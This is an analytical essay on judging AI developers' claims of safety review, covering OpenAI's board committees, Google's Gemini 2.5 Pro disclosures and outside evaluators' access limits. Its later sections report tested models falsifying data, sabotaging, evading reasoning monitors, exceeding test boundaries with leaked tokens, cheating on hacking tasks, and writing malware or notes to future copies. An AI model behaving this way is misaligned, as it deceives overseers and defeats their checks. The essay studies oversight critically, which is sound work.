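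OpenAI also has an older and more substantial answer, an investigation of Altman's firing by the law firm WilmerHale. A special committee of OpenAI's board hired the firm in December 2023, and it read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to the firing, that the directors had acted within their discretion, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security".

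The last finding does not show that Altman described safety reviews accurately. A director who catches the chief executive misreporting a safety approval may lose trust in him without believing that the product is dangerous. McCauley described the problem roughly that way in her deposition: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." WilmerHale also found that the old board's public statement of 17 November 2023, which accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it, accurately recounted the board's reasons. So the law firm's findings fit both versions of the DSB episodes.

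OpenAI's account of the investigation is itself a claim of outside review, and it states some of the six facts that a full claim would include. OpenAI named WilmerHale as the reviewer and described its access in detail. It also said that the firm had looked at the governance issues people had raised with the old board, which presumably included the DSB. But OpenAI published no finding about the DSB, and it did not release the report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted. The public has only a summary from the committee that commissioned the work and then expressed full confidence in Altman. Outsiders can't tell whether WilmerHale found an innocent explanation for the three approvals, confirmed Toner's account, or gave the matter little attention.

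The trial didn't settle whether Altman made false statements about the DSB either. In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit, which alleged that OpenAI betrayed its charitable mission by becoming a profit-seeking company (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Jurors could reject that claim whether or not they believed Murati, and a verdict for Musk would not have proved that Altman made the false statements. The trial was useful mainly because it produced sworn testimony, which journalists could not have compelled.

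### What Google said about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's case differed in that the company made its statements to the press and the public, there was no leadership crisis, and it became clear within months whether the statements were true.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had gone through "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". That statement does not mention outside testers. The next day Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that Google had not published a report because the release was "experimental", and that it had already run safety tests. By then Google had offered the model to all of its free users.

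The first model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, came out 22 days after the release and covered safety only briefly. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document that referred to "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google had signed international commitments in 2024 to explain whether and how outside bodies such as government institutes took part in testing. Yet it declined to answer direct questions about the UK AI Security Institute, according to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*. PauseAI campaigns against the company on this issue, but Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers objected to the refusal.

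Sixty of those lawmakers signed an open letter that PauseAI released on 29 August. In reply, Google told TIME that "as part of our development process" its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Google also told TIME that it had given UK AISI the model only after the 25 March release. Most readers of the first statement alone would conclude that UK AISI had tested the model before the public could use it.

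Google's statement is defensible only if the March version, which anyone could use for free, counts as unreleased. It would then be an experiment on the way to a finished product, and a test in April would still be part of development. The letter's signatories rejected this argument. OpenAI's o1 statement was similarly unclear about timing.

The evidence on timing is strong because it comes from Google's own admission, which doesn't make the company look good. Google named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and some or all of them may have worked on the model before launch. The public doesn't know what the institute did with the model or what it concluded.

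Google's publishing policy makes this kind of gap likely to recur. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said that it publishes a detailed technical report once per model family, that the report for the 2.5 series would follow general availability, and that it may revise model cards. Someone checking a launch-day claim may therefore have to wait for the technical report, and work from a model card that has changed since launch.

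### A claim that held up

Some review claims hold up when checked. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it wrote in the system card that it had engaged more than 50 experts to help it understand the model's risks. A month later, reporters were interviewing these experts. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester, told the Financial Times that he had used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent. The testers had examined the model over six months, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023).

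White could vouch only for his own part, so his account doesn't verify the figure of 50. But it does show that at least some of the testing was serious, and that OpenAI let a tester find something alarming and talk about it afterwards.

Other testers confirmed that they had taken part. OpenAI's claim was accurate, but two of these testers thought that the public should not rely on it too heavily. The Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off, had examined whether GPT-4 might act dangerously on its own. It called its testing so far "insufficient for many reasons", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*. Aviv Ovadya, another tester, concluded that this kind of adversarial testing was not enough by itself.

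The India case also involved GPT-4. In 2022, while outside experts were testing the model for OpenAI, Microsoft was trying it on Bing users without the DSB's clearance. The system card described the expert testing but not the Bing trial.

### How much these cases can support

Two failures, one omission, one misleading statement and one success don't give a usable rate. As in the invented example, the relevant rate is the share of refusals that developers follow with a lie. Even if both of Altman's disputed statements count as lies of this kind, which stretches the definition, two lies would be 5% of 40 refusals or 50% of four. Nobody has published how often the DSB refused anything, or how often executives reported its decisions correctly.

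The OpenAI cases also aren't independent of one another. They involve one chief executive, one safety body and roughly one year, and several of the witnesses had fallen out with the chief executive. Readers can learn a good deal from them about OpenAI in that period, but much less about Anthropic or Google, or about OpenAI in 2026.

The public record probably underrepresents both true claims and vague, misleading ones. An accurate report to a board isn't news and rarely comes up in a lawsuit. Directors and journalists could catch these false statements only because the statements were specific. A vague claim that a committee "reviewed" a model would have given Toner nothing to compare with the documents.

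These cases suggest that executives will sometimes risk a specific false claim even when the listener can check it. By Toner's and Murati's accounts, Altman did so twice, with colleagues who could find out by asking. The board removed him on 17 November 2023, partly because it no longer believed what he told it, but OpenAI agreed to take him back four days later.

It is harder to say whether the same behaviour carries over to public statements. Outsiders can check less than directors can, so a false public claim is less likely to be exposed. But lawyers and press officers usually review a public announcement, and a false one can break the law, whereas a remark at a board meeting is one person's words. I would guess that this review removes most outright falsehoods but leaves sentences like Google's, which are literally defensible but give the wrong impression about timing.

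The checks were simple. Toner requested documents, Murati spoke to the general counsel, and TIME got a date from Google. Toner and Murati got answers because their positions inside the company obliged others to respond. TIME had no such position, and Google answered only after five months and a letter from 60 parliamentarians.

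## Can a committee of the company's own board count as an independent reviewer?

Company directors can usually get answers that outsiders can't, as Toner did, which is a good reason to use them as reviewers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a well-documented example. It has changed a lot since OpenAI created it six months after Altman's firing and return.

Five questions help in judging such a committee. Who appoints and removes its members? Does it get information other than management's briefings? Does it have its own staff? Does it publish its decisions? Has it ever refused or delayed anything?

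### From advice to a veto

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024. It was led by four directors, Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior employees also joined, including the heads of security and of preparedness. Six of the nine original members therefore worked for the company whose safety decisions they were to examine. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, where Altman also had a seat. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that some observers expected little or no independent oversight from a panel of insiders, and Fortune (2024) described Altman's role in particular as open to question.

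The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes. OpenAI then reorganised it, according to *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, along with Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer listed as members. The committee gained the authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release.

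OpenAI called the new committee independent. heise online questioned this because all the members were OpenAI directors, and contrasted the committee with Meta's Oversight Board. That board rules on disputed content on Meta's platforms. Its members hold no other position at Meta, and Meta has to follow its decisions.

By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was describing the authority to delay a release as the SSC's own, without mentioning the full board. The SSC's powers may have changed, or OpenAI may just have shortened its description of them. The board had set out those powers in a written resolution on 15 September 2024, the day before the public announcement, but OpenAI had not published the resolution as of November 2025, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

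### What the attorneys general required

In 2025 the SSC's powers became part of a deal with two American states. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a business under the nonprofit's control. It then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan. The Delaware attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

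After negotiations, OpenAI left the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) includes these terms, and Delaware's are similar:

- The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit, not of the company.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even for a model that OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow.
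- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The SSC's chair may not be a director of the company. The chair can still attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information its directors receive.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
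- OpenAI must tell the attorney general before it materially changes the SSC's authority.

These powers go well beyond delaying a release. The second is especially valuable because a reviewer that can only apply the developer's rules can do nothing when those rules are too weak.

The approval right is harder to assess because it has to be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and nobody has told the public what that practice was. The wording implies that the SSC was already approving some decisions before October 2025. If management briefed the committee and went ahead unless somebody objected, the contract might preserve that arrangement. OpenAI has to give the contract to the attorney general, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish it.

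The memorandum is also better evidence of what OpenAI must do in future than of what the SSC had done so far. In it, California's attorney general stated that he was relying solely on information and assurances that OpenAI had provided and asserted to be accurate. His office was partly in the same position as the outsider in the earlier examples, though it could go to court if the assurances proved false.

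### Who the members are, and who chooses them

The nonprofit's board created the SSC and decides which directors sit on it. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain found that all but one of the nonprofit's and the company's directors sat on both boards, which makes the nonprofit's control of the committee a weaker safeguard. The exception must have been Kolter, because he chairs the SSC and its chair may not sit on the company's board. Every other member of the SSC was therefore also a director of the company whose models the committee reviews.

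The attorneys general set fairly mild requirements to address this overlap. They required that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director serve only the nonprofit. Directors with both roles must also take annual training on their separate duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC in September 2026. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. His arrival seems to meet Delaware's version of the requirement about seven weeks before the deadline, and gives the committee a second member who knows the technology well.

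The rest of the committee's membership in late 2026 is less certain. Kolter was chair when the restructuring took effect, and OpenAI named the other three members in 2024. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, praised the "other members of the SSC" for taking the risks seriously but did not name them.

An SSC member who obstructs a profitable release has some protection from the company's shareholders. They can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, but a cautious director who lost that seat could still serve on the SSC. The nonprofit's other directors would be more likely to remove a dissenting member from the committee.

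The nonprofit's financial interest in the company is a subtler problem, and it would remain even if the two boards were completely separate. The restructuring left the nonprofit with a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the SSC towards faster releases. Even a director who cared only about the nonprofit would know that a delay might reduce the money it has for charity. The rule that only the mission counts is meant to exclude this reasoning, but outsiders can't observe what the directors weighed.

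### What the committee can find out

In 2024, OpenAI wrote that its leadership would brief the SSC on safety evaluations for major releases. It also promised the committee regular technical reports and contact with the safety and security teams. All of this information comes from the company, although a researcher may be franker about a worrying result than an executive with a launch date to meet.

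Since the restructuring, the chair can also sit in on the company's board meetings. This would help if management told the company's directors something it left out of a briefing for the SSC. It would not have helped with the Indian test of GPT-4, because nobody told the directors about that test.

A potentially more useful clause in the California memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit access to its research, models and employees, free of charge, whenever the nonprofit reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The SSC could use this clause to question the people who ran a test or to have it rerun. But the right belongs to the nonprofit as a whole, so the committee might need support from directors who also sit on the company's board. OpenAI has not said whether the SSC has ever used this right.

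Some checking of this kind would be worthwhile even if management is entirely honest. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 22 September it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set up the earlier evaluation wrongly. If the SSC was briefed on HealthBench scores before the release, it presumably saw the wrong ones. HealthBench has little to do with catastrophic risk, but a similar mistake in a test of hacking ability could matter a great deal.

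Such checks take time and skill, and the committee may have little of either. Not For Private Gain called it "unrealistic" to expect part-time directors to oversee a company with thousands of employees, and asked OpenAI to give the SSC full-time staff and expert consultants. OpenAI said in 2024 that the original committee would consult outside experts, and named two former cybersecurity officials. But it mentioned no staff working for the committee in either of its 2024 announcements, and the California memorandum doesn't require any. The committee could have staff whom OpenAI has never mentioned. If it doesn't, the people who prepare its evidence work for the management it oversees.

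The safety evidence for Astra included a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding tool, a new set of alignment tests, and several rounds of attacks on the safeguards. A director with a full-time job elsewhere can read a summary of this much evidence but would struggle to find a flaw in it.

### What the committee is known to have decided

The public has seen one substantial product of the SSC's work, the recommendations from its 90-day review, which OpenAI summarised in September 2024. They concerned governance, security and transparency in general. OpenAI reported no finding from the committee on o1. Five months later the company wrote that the SSC "performs oversight of major model releases", which describes what the committee routinely does rather than a decision it made.

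GPT-6 Astra was a harder case than o1 because it had a Critical rating for cybersecurity. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, held back larger training runs until 28 August, and postponed parts of the release while it strengthened the safeguards. It then concluded that those safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. OpenAI attributed all of these actions and judgments to "we" and did not mention the SSC.

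OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release two days later, did not mention the committee either. It did disclose some bad news. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed the model to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes escape OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI wrote that it took the trend seriously and that Astra was better aligned overall. A board committee exists to make or question this kind of judgement, about whether to accept a weakness in exchange for improvements elsewhere, but readers of the overview don't learn whether the SSC did so.

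This omission is only weak evidence that the SSC played no part, because the overview is short and refers readers to a much longer system card, and a company may say "we" about a decision its directors took. But readers have no more reason to attribute the delays to the SSC than to management.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

It is also unclear who decided to withhold OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. The report attributes the decision to OpenAI without naming a person or committee behind it.

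In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) called the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI had made it without a government. He gave the company credit but argued that no private developer should make such decisions, because having the best model on the market is so profitable and rivals may take advantage of any delay. He did not discuss the SSC.

At least three accounts fit the known facts. Jain's team or OpenAI's leadership may have decided before the model reached the SSC. The SSC may have refused approval, and Jain then explained why as the company's spokesperson. Or management and the SSC may have agreed after a briefing. The first seems most likely, since Jain spoke of an internal bar the model had failed to reach, and managers usually withdraw a product themselves when its tests go badly.

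If the SSC did block the release, OpenAI missed an opportunity by not saying so. One documented refusal would have made every later claim of SSC approval more believable, though it would also have revealed that management had wanted to release a model its own directors considered unsafe.

### How much a record without refusals proves

OpenAI has not reported in any of these statements, from o1 to GPT-6.1 Astra, that the SSC refused or delayed a release. Robert Weissman of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen made a similar but broader criticism of the restructuring. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of the business was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values.

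Weissman is right that the public lacks evidence, but a veto can work even if nobody uses it. If managers expect the SSC to reject a weak safety case, they will fix the problem first or withdraw the model. A strict committee with cautious managers could therefore have the same public record as a committee that approves everything.

A longer record should help distinguish a strict committee from a lenient one, because managers won't always predict what a strict committee will accept. Suppose a strict committee would delay one major release in ten even after management had done its best to meet its standards. It would have a 35% chance of getting through ten releases without a delay, but only a 12% chance of getting through twenty. A long record without delays would therefore be evidence that the committee is lenient. But this test needs a complete record, and outsiders have only what OpenAI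 chose to announce.

### Two other arrangements

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has tried to make its overseers more independent of the company. It said in 2023 that the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The trustees elect some of the company's directors, and that share is designed to grow to a majority. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

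The trust is more independent than the SSC on appointments, but it is a weaker reviewer of any particular model because its main power is over who sits on the board, not what the company releases. The other questions are also harder to apply to the trust, since a trustee's refusal would show up in the choice of directors rather than in a delayed launch. The trustees still have to rely on the company for much of what they need to know about its behavior.

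Other developers make review claims that don't involve directors, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a claim provides no information on the five questions. But Google's claim was easier to check in one respect than OpenAI's claim about o1, because Google had named an outside institute and TIME could ask for a specific date.

### Directors or outsiders?

The SSC can stop a release, while an outside evaluator such as METR can only publish a warning. Unlike outside evaluators, directors also owe legal duties of loyalty and care, which the California memorandum ties to the nonprofit's mission. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the SSC let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons.

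Before the attorneys general could act on an SSC decision, they would have to learn about it. OpenAI has to report changes to the SSC's powers, but the memorandum does not require it to report the committee's individual decisions. The regular meetings that the memorandum provides for involve a different committee of the nonprofit and the company's senior staff. Not For Private Gain therefore wanted the states to insist on written records, made at the time, of how the SSC reached each important decision.

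The committee's formal power may also be weaker in practice. The board that fired Altman in 2023 had the legal right to do so, but he returned within days. An SSC that halted a major product against management's wishes could face similar pressure from employees, investors and customers. Directors who remember 2023 might prefer to ask for another safeguard and let the launch go ahead.

The SSC is therefore independent of the team that ships a model and, since Altman left the committee, partly independent of management, but it isn't independent of OpenAI's interests. Its approval may still be worth something, since directors also have reason to fear being blamed for a disaster. Outsiders can't tell how much it is worth, because nobody knows how lenient the committee is. A committee with excellent formal powers could still be as lenient as the reviewer in the invented example whose approval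 gave an outsider almost no information.

When he joined, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A bare statement that the SSC reviewed a model doesn't meet that standard, but a dated decision in the committee's own words, with its reasons and any dissent, would come much closer.

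## What does outside testing before a release establish, and what can a reader check?

Outside evaluators come closer than a board committee to the standard Christiano set, because they run the model themselves and sometimes publish what they find. Usually, a developer gives an organisation such as Apollo Research or the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) an unreleased model for a few days or weeks, the organisation tests it, and the developer includes a summary in the system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by nine outside organisations and names five of them.

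### What the contract allows

What an evaluator can publish depends first on its contract. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with evaluators. Under one of them, an evaluator may publish its findings for non-commercial purposes if it reveals none of OpenAI's confidential information and OpenAI approves the text in writing first. OpenAI said it checks these texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It gave three examples of reports published after such a review, including METR's on GPT-5, but none of changes it had requested or reports it had blocked.

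The definition of confidential information covers models that the public can't yet use, including individual versions of them, and whatever an evaluator produces with them. Results from an early checkpoint can therefore stay confidential after customers receive a later one. If the developer cancels a release, it can keep all the results private. If an evaluator working under these terms had advised against releasing the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it would have needed OpenAI's permission to tell the public. Most of the outside tests that people can read about are of models that the developer later released, so they are a poor guide to how often evaluators object.

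Another contract excerpt allows researchers to publish results from a generally available model without approval, and most of its confidentiality obligations end after two years. But OpenAI treats the terms of at least some agreements as confidential, so an evaluator may need permission to say what it was not allowed to publish.

### Which version, and with which safeguards

The developer then gives the evaluator access to a checkpoint, and the right version depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. To find out what a malicious user could do with the model, the evaluator needs a version without safeguards, since refusals would hide the model's ability. The safeguards need to be on if the evaluator is testing how well they limit misuse by customers.

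SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, measured Astra's knowledge with OpenAI's blocking systems off, tried a version trained to refuse nothing, and tested two configurations with safeguards. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. In OpenAI's own test of severe biology requests, Astra responded safely 99.8% of the time, even without the additional blocking systems. The two tests used different requests and standards, and SecureBio has noted that answers that aren't refusals vary a lot in risk. Still, someone who saw only OpenAI's figure would probably think the protection was stronger than SecureBio found it to be.

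Evaluators also want to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Apollo had three days with Astra and could see its reasoning on two of them. A restriction on one evaluation can also weaken the next. Apollo had never had access to the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra's rate of recognising tests with that of the older GPT-5.5.

OpenAI described the version Apollo tested as "near-final" and "representative". That may well be accurate, but without technical proof that the tested and released versions match, outsiders have to trust the developer.

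### What a few days can show

Outside testers can prove that a problem exists much more easily than that it doesn't. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, an evaluator that runs 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. A service that handled a million such tasks a day would produce about 100 dangerous actions in that time.

More computing power helps testers find rare behaviour, but some tests also take time to design and interpret. AISI did not finish testing how well monitors could catch Astra while it worked as an agent, taking many steps with software tools. It wrote that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

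A harder problem is that models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo put Astra in six simulated settings where it might deceive people or sabotage work. In one, a research task on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 50.6% of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

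A simple calculation shows why Apollo was so cautious. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. The measured rate of misbehaviour is then

measured rate = rate when unsuspecting × share of runs in which the model suspects nothing

If Astra suspects nothing in half the runs, a measured rate of 0.17% implies 0.34% in ordinary use, which is still low. If it suspects nothing in only one run in a hundred, the same measurement implies 17%. Apollo could count only the suspicions that Astra wrote down, so it couldn't tell which case was closer to the truth. Both estimates also assume that Astra behaves perfectly whenever it is suspicious, which is a guess.

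Something similar happened earlier in 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because early versions of the model showed so much awareness of being tested. It would be true to say that Apollo tested Opus 4.6, but Apollo didn't want the test counted as evidence for or against the model.

Evaluators could make their tests more convincing by connecting them to real systems, but this is risky. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI acknowledged that AISI and Irregular, a private security firm, had seen models go beyond the intended boundaries of their tests. In one incident, GPT-5.6 Sol reused access tokens that another agent had left behind and tried to recover accounts. OpenAI said it would review its procedures for third-party testing, and on 1 October 2026 AISI published an update on the security of its own evaluations. Stricter containment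 seems sensible after such incidents, but it may make the tests easier for models to recognise.

Even a simple score can mislead. In AISI's hacking tests, models have to find a hidden string while following set rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that all five models tried prohibited actions or shortcuts, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. An evaluator that counted every recovered string as a success could overestimate a model's skill. Evaluators therefore have to examine what the model did in each run, and a short testing period leaves less time for that.

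### Nine outside organisations and one model

The Astra card contains a lot of outside evidence, some of it unfavourable to the model.

| Tester | What it examined | Main finding | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Whether Astra stays within its instructions, and whether people can monitor its reasoning | Unauthorised attacks in simulated hacking tasks, and greater control over its written reasoning | Simulated settings, and no completed agent tests of monitoring |
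| Apollo | Deception and sabotage | Rare falsification of data | Three days, and frequent awareness of testing |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and refusals | Record scores on two virology tests, and stronger refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol | Refusals measured on SecureBio's own set of requests |
| Irregular | Hacking ability | 86 of 226 challenges solved, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol | No success against fully hardened targets |
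| Gray Swan | Malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads | Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol | A fixed set of attacks |
| Four unnamed firms | Ways round the safeguards | Nothing that met the criteria for a serious jailbreak | Outsiders don't know whom to ask |

OpenAI did not report that any of these organisations approved the release. It wrote that its internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and its leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient. That sentence doesn't mention the board's Safety and Security Committee. An accurate claim about Astra's review would therefore be that outsiders tested versions of it and OpenAI's own people approved it.

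AISI's results are the best argument for outside testing. Before the release, OpenAI built a test that gave models extremely hard hacking tasks with a tempting but unauthorised target within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. AISI also gave Astra difficult hacking tasks, but in its simulation, internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and earlier attempts at the task had failed.

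Astra took malicious actions outside its assignment in 60 of 499 of AISI's runs. It wrote harmful code for an open-source project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. In some runs it first made useful contributions to gain their trust. When AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it acted maliciously in only 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI's own test for much the same behavior had found none.

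Other language models simulated all the tools, and Astra sometimes noticed mistakes in the simulation. AISI cautioned that if Astra attacked only when it correctly judged that nothing was real, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But AISI also noted that, in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

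Outside testers can miss problems too. The four unnamed firms found no jailbreak that met the criteria for a serious one, which required the model to give prohibited help and remain capable while doing so. OpenAI's own searches found new techniques that got the model to help develop attacks, and the company then added protections. Its team could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and one part of the team's automated work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the model under attack. The firms had more access than ordinary customers but less than OpenAI's team, and they may have started after some of the fixes. Their failure to find a serious jailbreak is encouraging, but how much it shows depends heavily on how hard they were able to look.

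Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts gave Astra more time and many cooperating copies, and saw it break into a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI placed the model at its Critical level, though it could have made Astra look less dangerous by putting more weight on Irregular's result.

### Facts an evaluator has to take on trust

An evaluator that can only use a model cannot verify some facts about it. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR estimated that the model had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person roughly two hours and 17 minutes. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the ways it had considered, such as by greatly speeding up AI research. But it also listed assumptions behind that conclusion for which it relied on OpenAI's assurances.

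One of METR's assumptions was that OpenAI had not changed GPT-5's design in a way that let it do much more reasoning without writing it down. METR read the model's written reasoning partly to check whether it was underperforming on purpose, and would have learned much less if the model could do the relevant thinking silently. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report, a requirement it said did not apply to its other reports.

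A list like METR's lets others see what would have to be false for the conclusion to fail, and can suggest what to measure next. By September 2026, AISI was measuring how much Astra could do without written reasoning. It found that the model had a 50% chance of solving competition maths problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would make the figure too high. Astra also followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning in 93% of AISI's samples, up from 48%.

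These results make written reasoning a less reliable guide to what Astra is doing, but AISI didn't test whether Astra evades monitors and couldn't establish why the model had changed. OpenAI wrote that it was "fairly confident" there had been no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training, and "quite confident" that design changes didn't explain the increased control. It was reasonable to publish these hedged statements, but checking them would require the training records, which an evaluator with a few days' access to the model doesn't normally see. Evaluators who work inside a laboratory for longer might see them.

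In its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR published figures for the length of task the model could complete, but declined to call them robust. Quoting such a figure without that warning can make METR sound much more certain than it was.

### A sentence about METR and a review by METR

Developers often summarize an outside evaluation in very few words. In the summary of its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its new model remained well below the company's human engineers at AI research and was improving at about the expected rate. It added that testing by METR "was consistent with this conclusion".

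"Consistent with" is a weak phrase, because a test that is too short or too easy to contradict a conclusion will give results consistent with it even if the conclusion is false. METR may have had strong evidence for Anthropic's view, but a reader can't tell from the summary sentence how long METR worked, what it ran, or whether it would have put the conclusion the same way.

METR has also published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In these reports, Anthropic argues that a danger, such as a model sabotaging the company's work, is acceptably low. METR's job was to examine the argument and the evidence for it, not to test a model. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage, METR agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible, but disagreed with some of the reasoning.

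The published review makes Anthropic's claims about it much easier to check. If Anthropic says that METR agreed with its assessment, anyone can look up how far METR agreed and which arguments it found weak.

A reviewer of a developer's report still depends on the evidence the developer supplies. METR could agree that the evidence supports a conclusion without knowing whether the developer had run another test with a worse result. METR's agreement also isn't permission to release a model. But a specific disagreement in METR's own words is more informative than Anthropic's one-sentence summary of a test, since that summary could describe a thorough or a superficial evaluation.

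### Why a printed adverse finding is better evidence

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that Apollo, an outside tester, had advised against using an early version of the model, either inside the company or outside, because it deceived people strategically so often. In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading malware or left hidden notes for later copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably not have worked.

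Anthropic later released another version. It attributed much of the trouble to the early version's willingness to follow harmful instructions, and wrote that further training had largely fixed this. Anthropic itself judged whether the fix had worked. But the public did learn that an outside evaluator had objected to the early version, whereas objections from board committees almost never become public.

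A published adverse finding is stronger evidence of honest reporting than a favourable one, because a selective developer would be less likely to print it. Suppose outside testers find a serious problem in 60% of models. Half of all developers print whatever the testers find, and the other half normally print only favourable findings. Both kinds of developer would print the favourable findings for the remaining 40% of models, so a favourable finding doesn't help an outsider tell them apart. An outsider who began with 50% confidence that the developer reports honestly should remain at 50% after reading one.

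Now suppose the card contains an adverse finding. An honest developer prints one for 60% of its models. If a selective developer publishes one in ten of its adverse findings, it prints one for 6%. The adverse finding is ten times as likely to come from the honest developer, so a reader's confidence that the developer reports honestly should rise from 50% to about 91%. The favourable findings in the same card should become somewhat more believable too.

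The argument is weaker if the tester is likely to publish anyway, because a selective developer may then print the bad news to avoid appearing to hide it. If it did so half the time, a printed adverse finding would raise confidence that the developer isn't selective to only 67%. AISI was able to publish its results on Astra and later did, so OpenAI may deserve a little less credit for printing those than for printing Apollo's view that Apollo's own reassuring numbers weren't substantial evidence.

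Developers can also disclose some bad news with little harm to themselves. Apollo's advice on Opus 4 concerned a version that customers would never use, and Anthropic could say it had already dealt with the problem. Publishing the same advice about the final model on the day of its release would have been harder. A developer could also disclose a mild problem to win trust for more important claims, though Apollo's advice was not mild.

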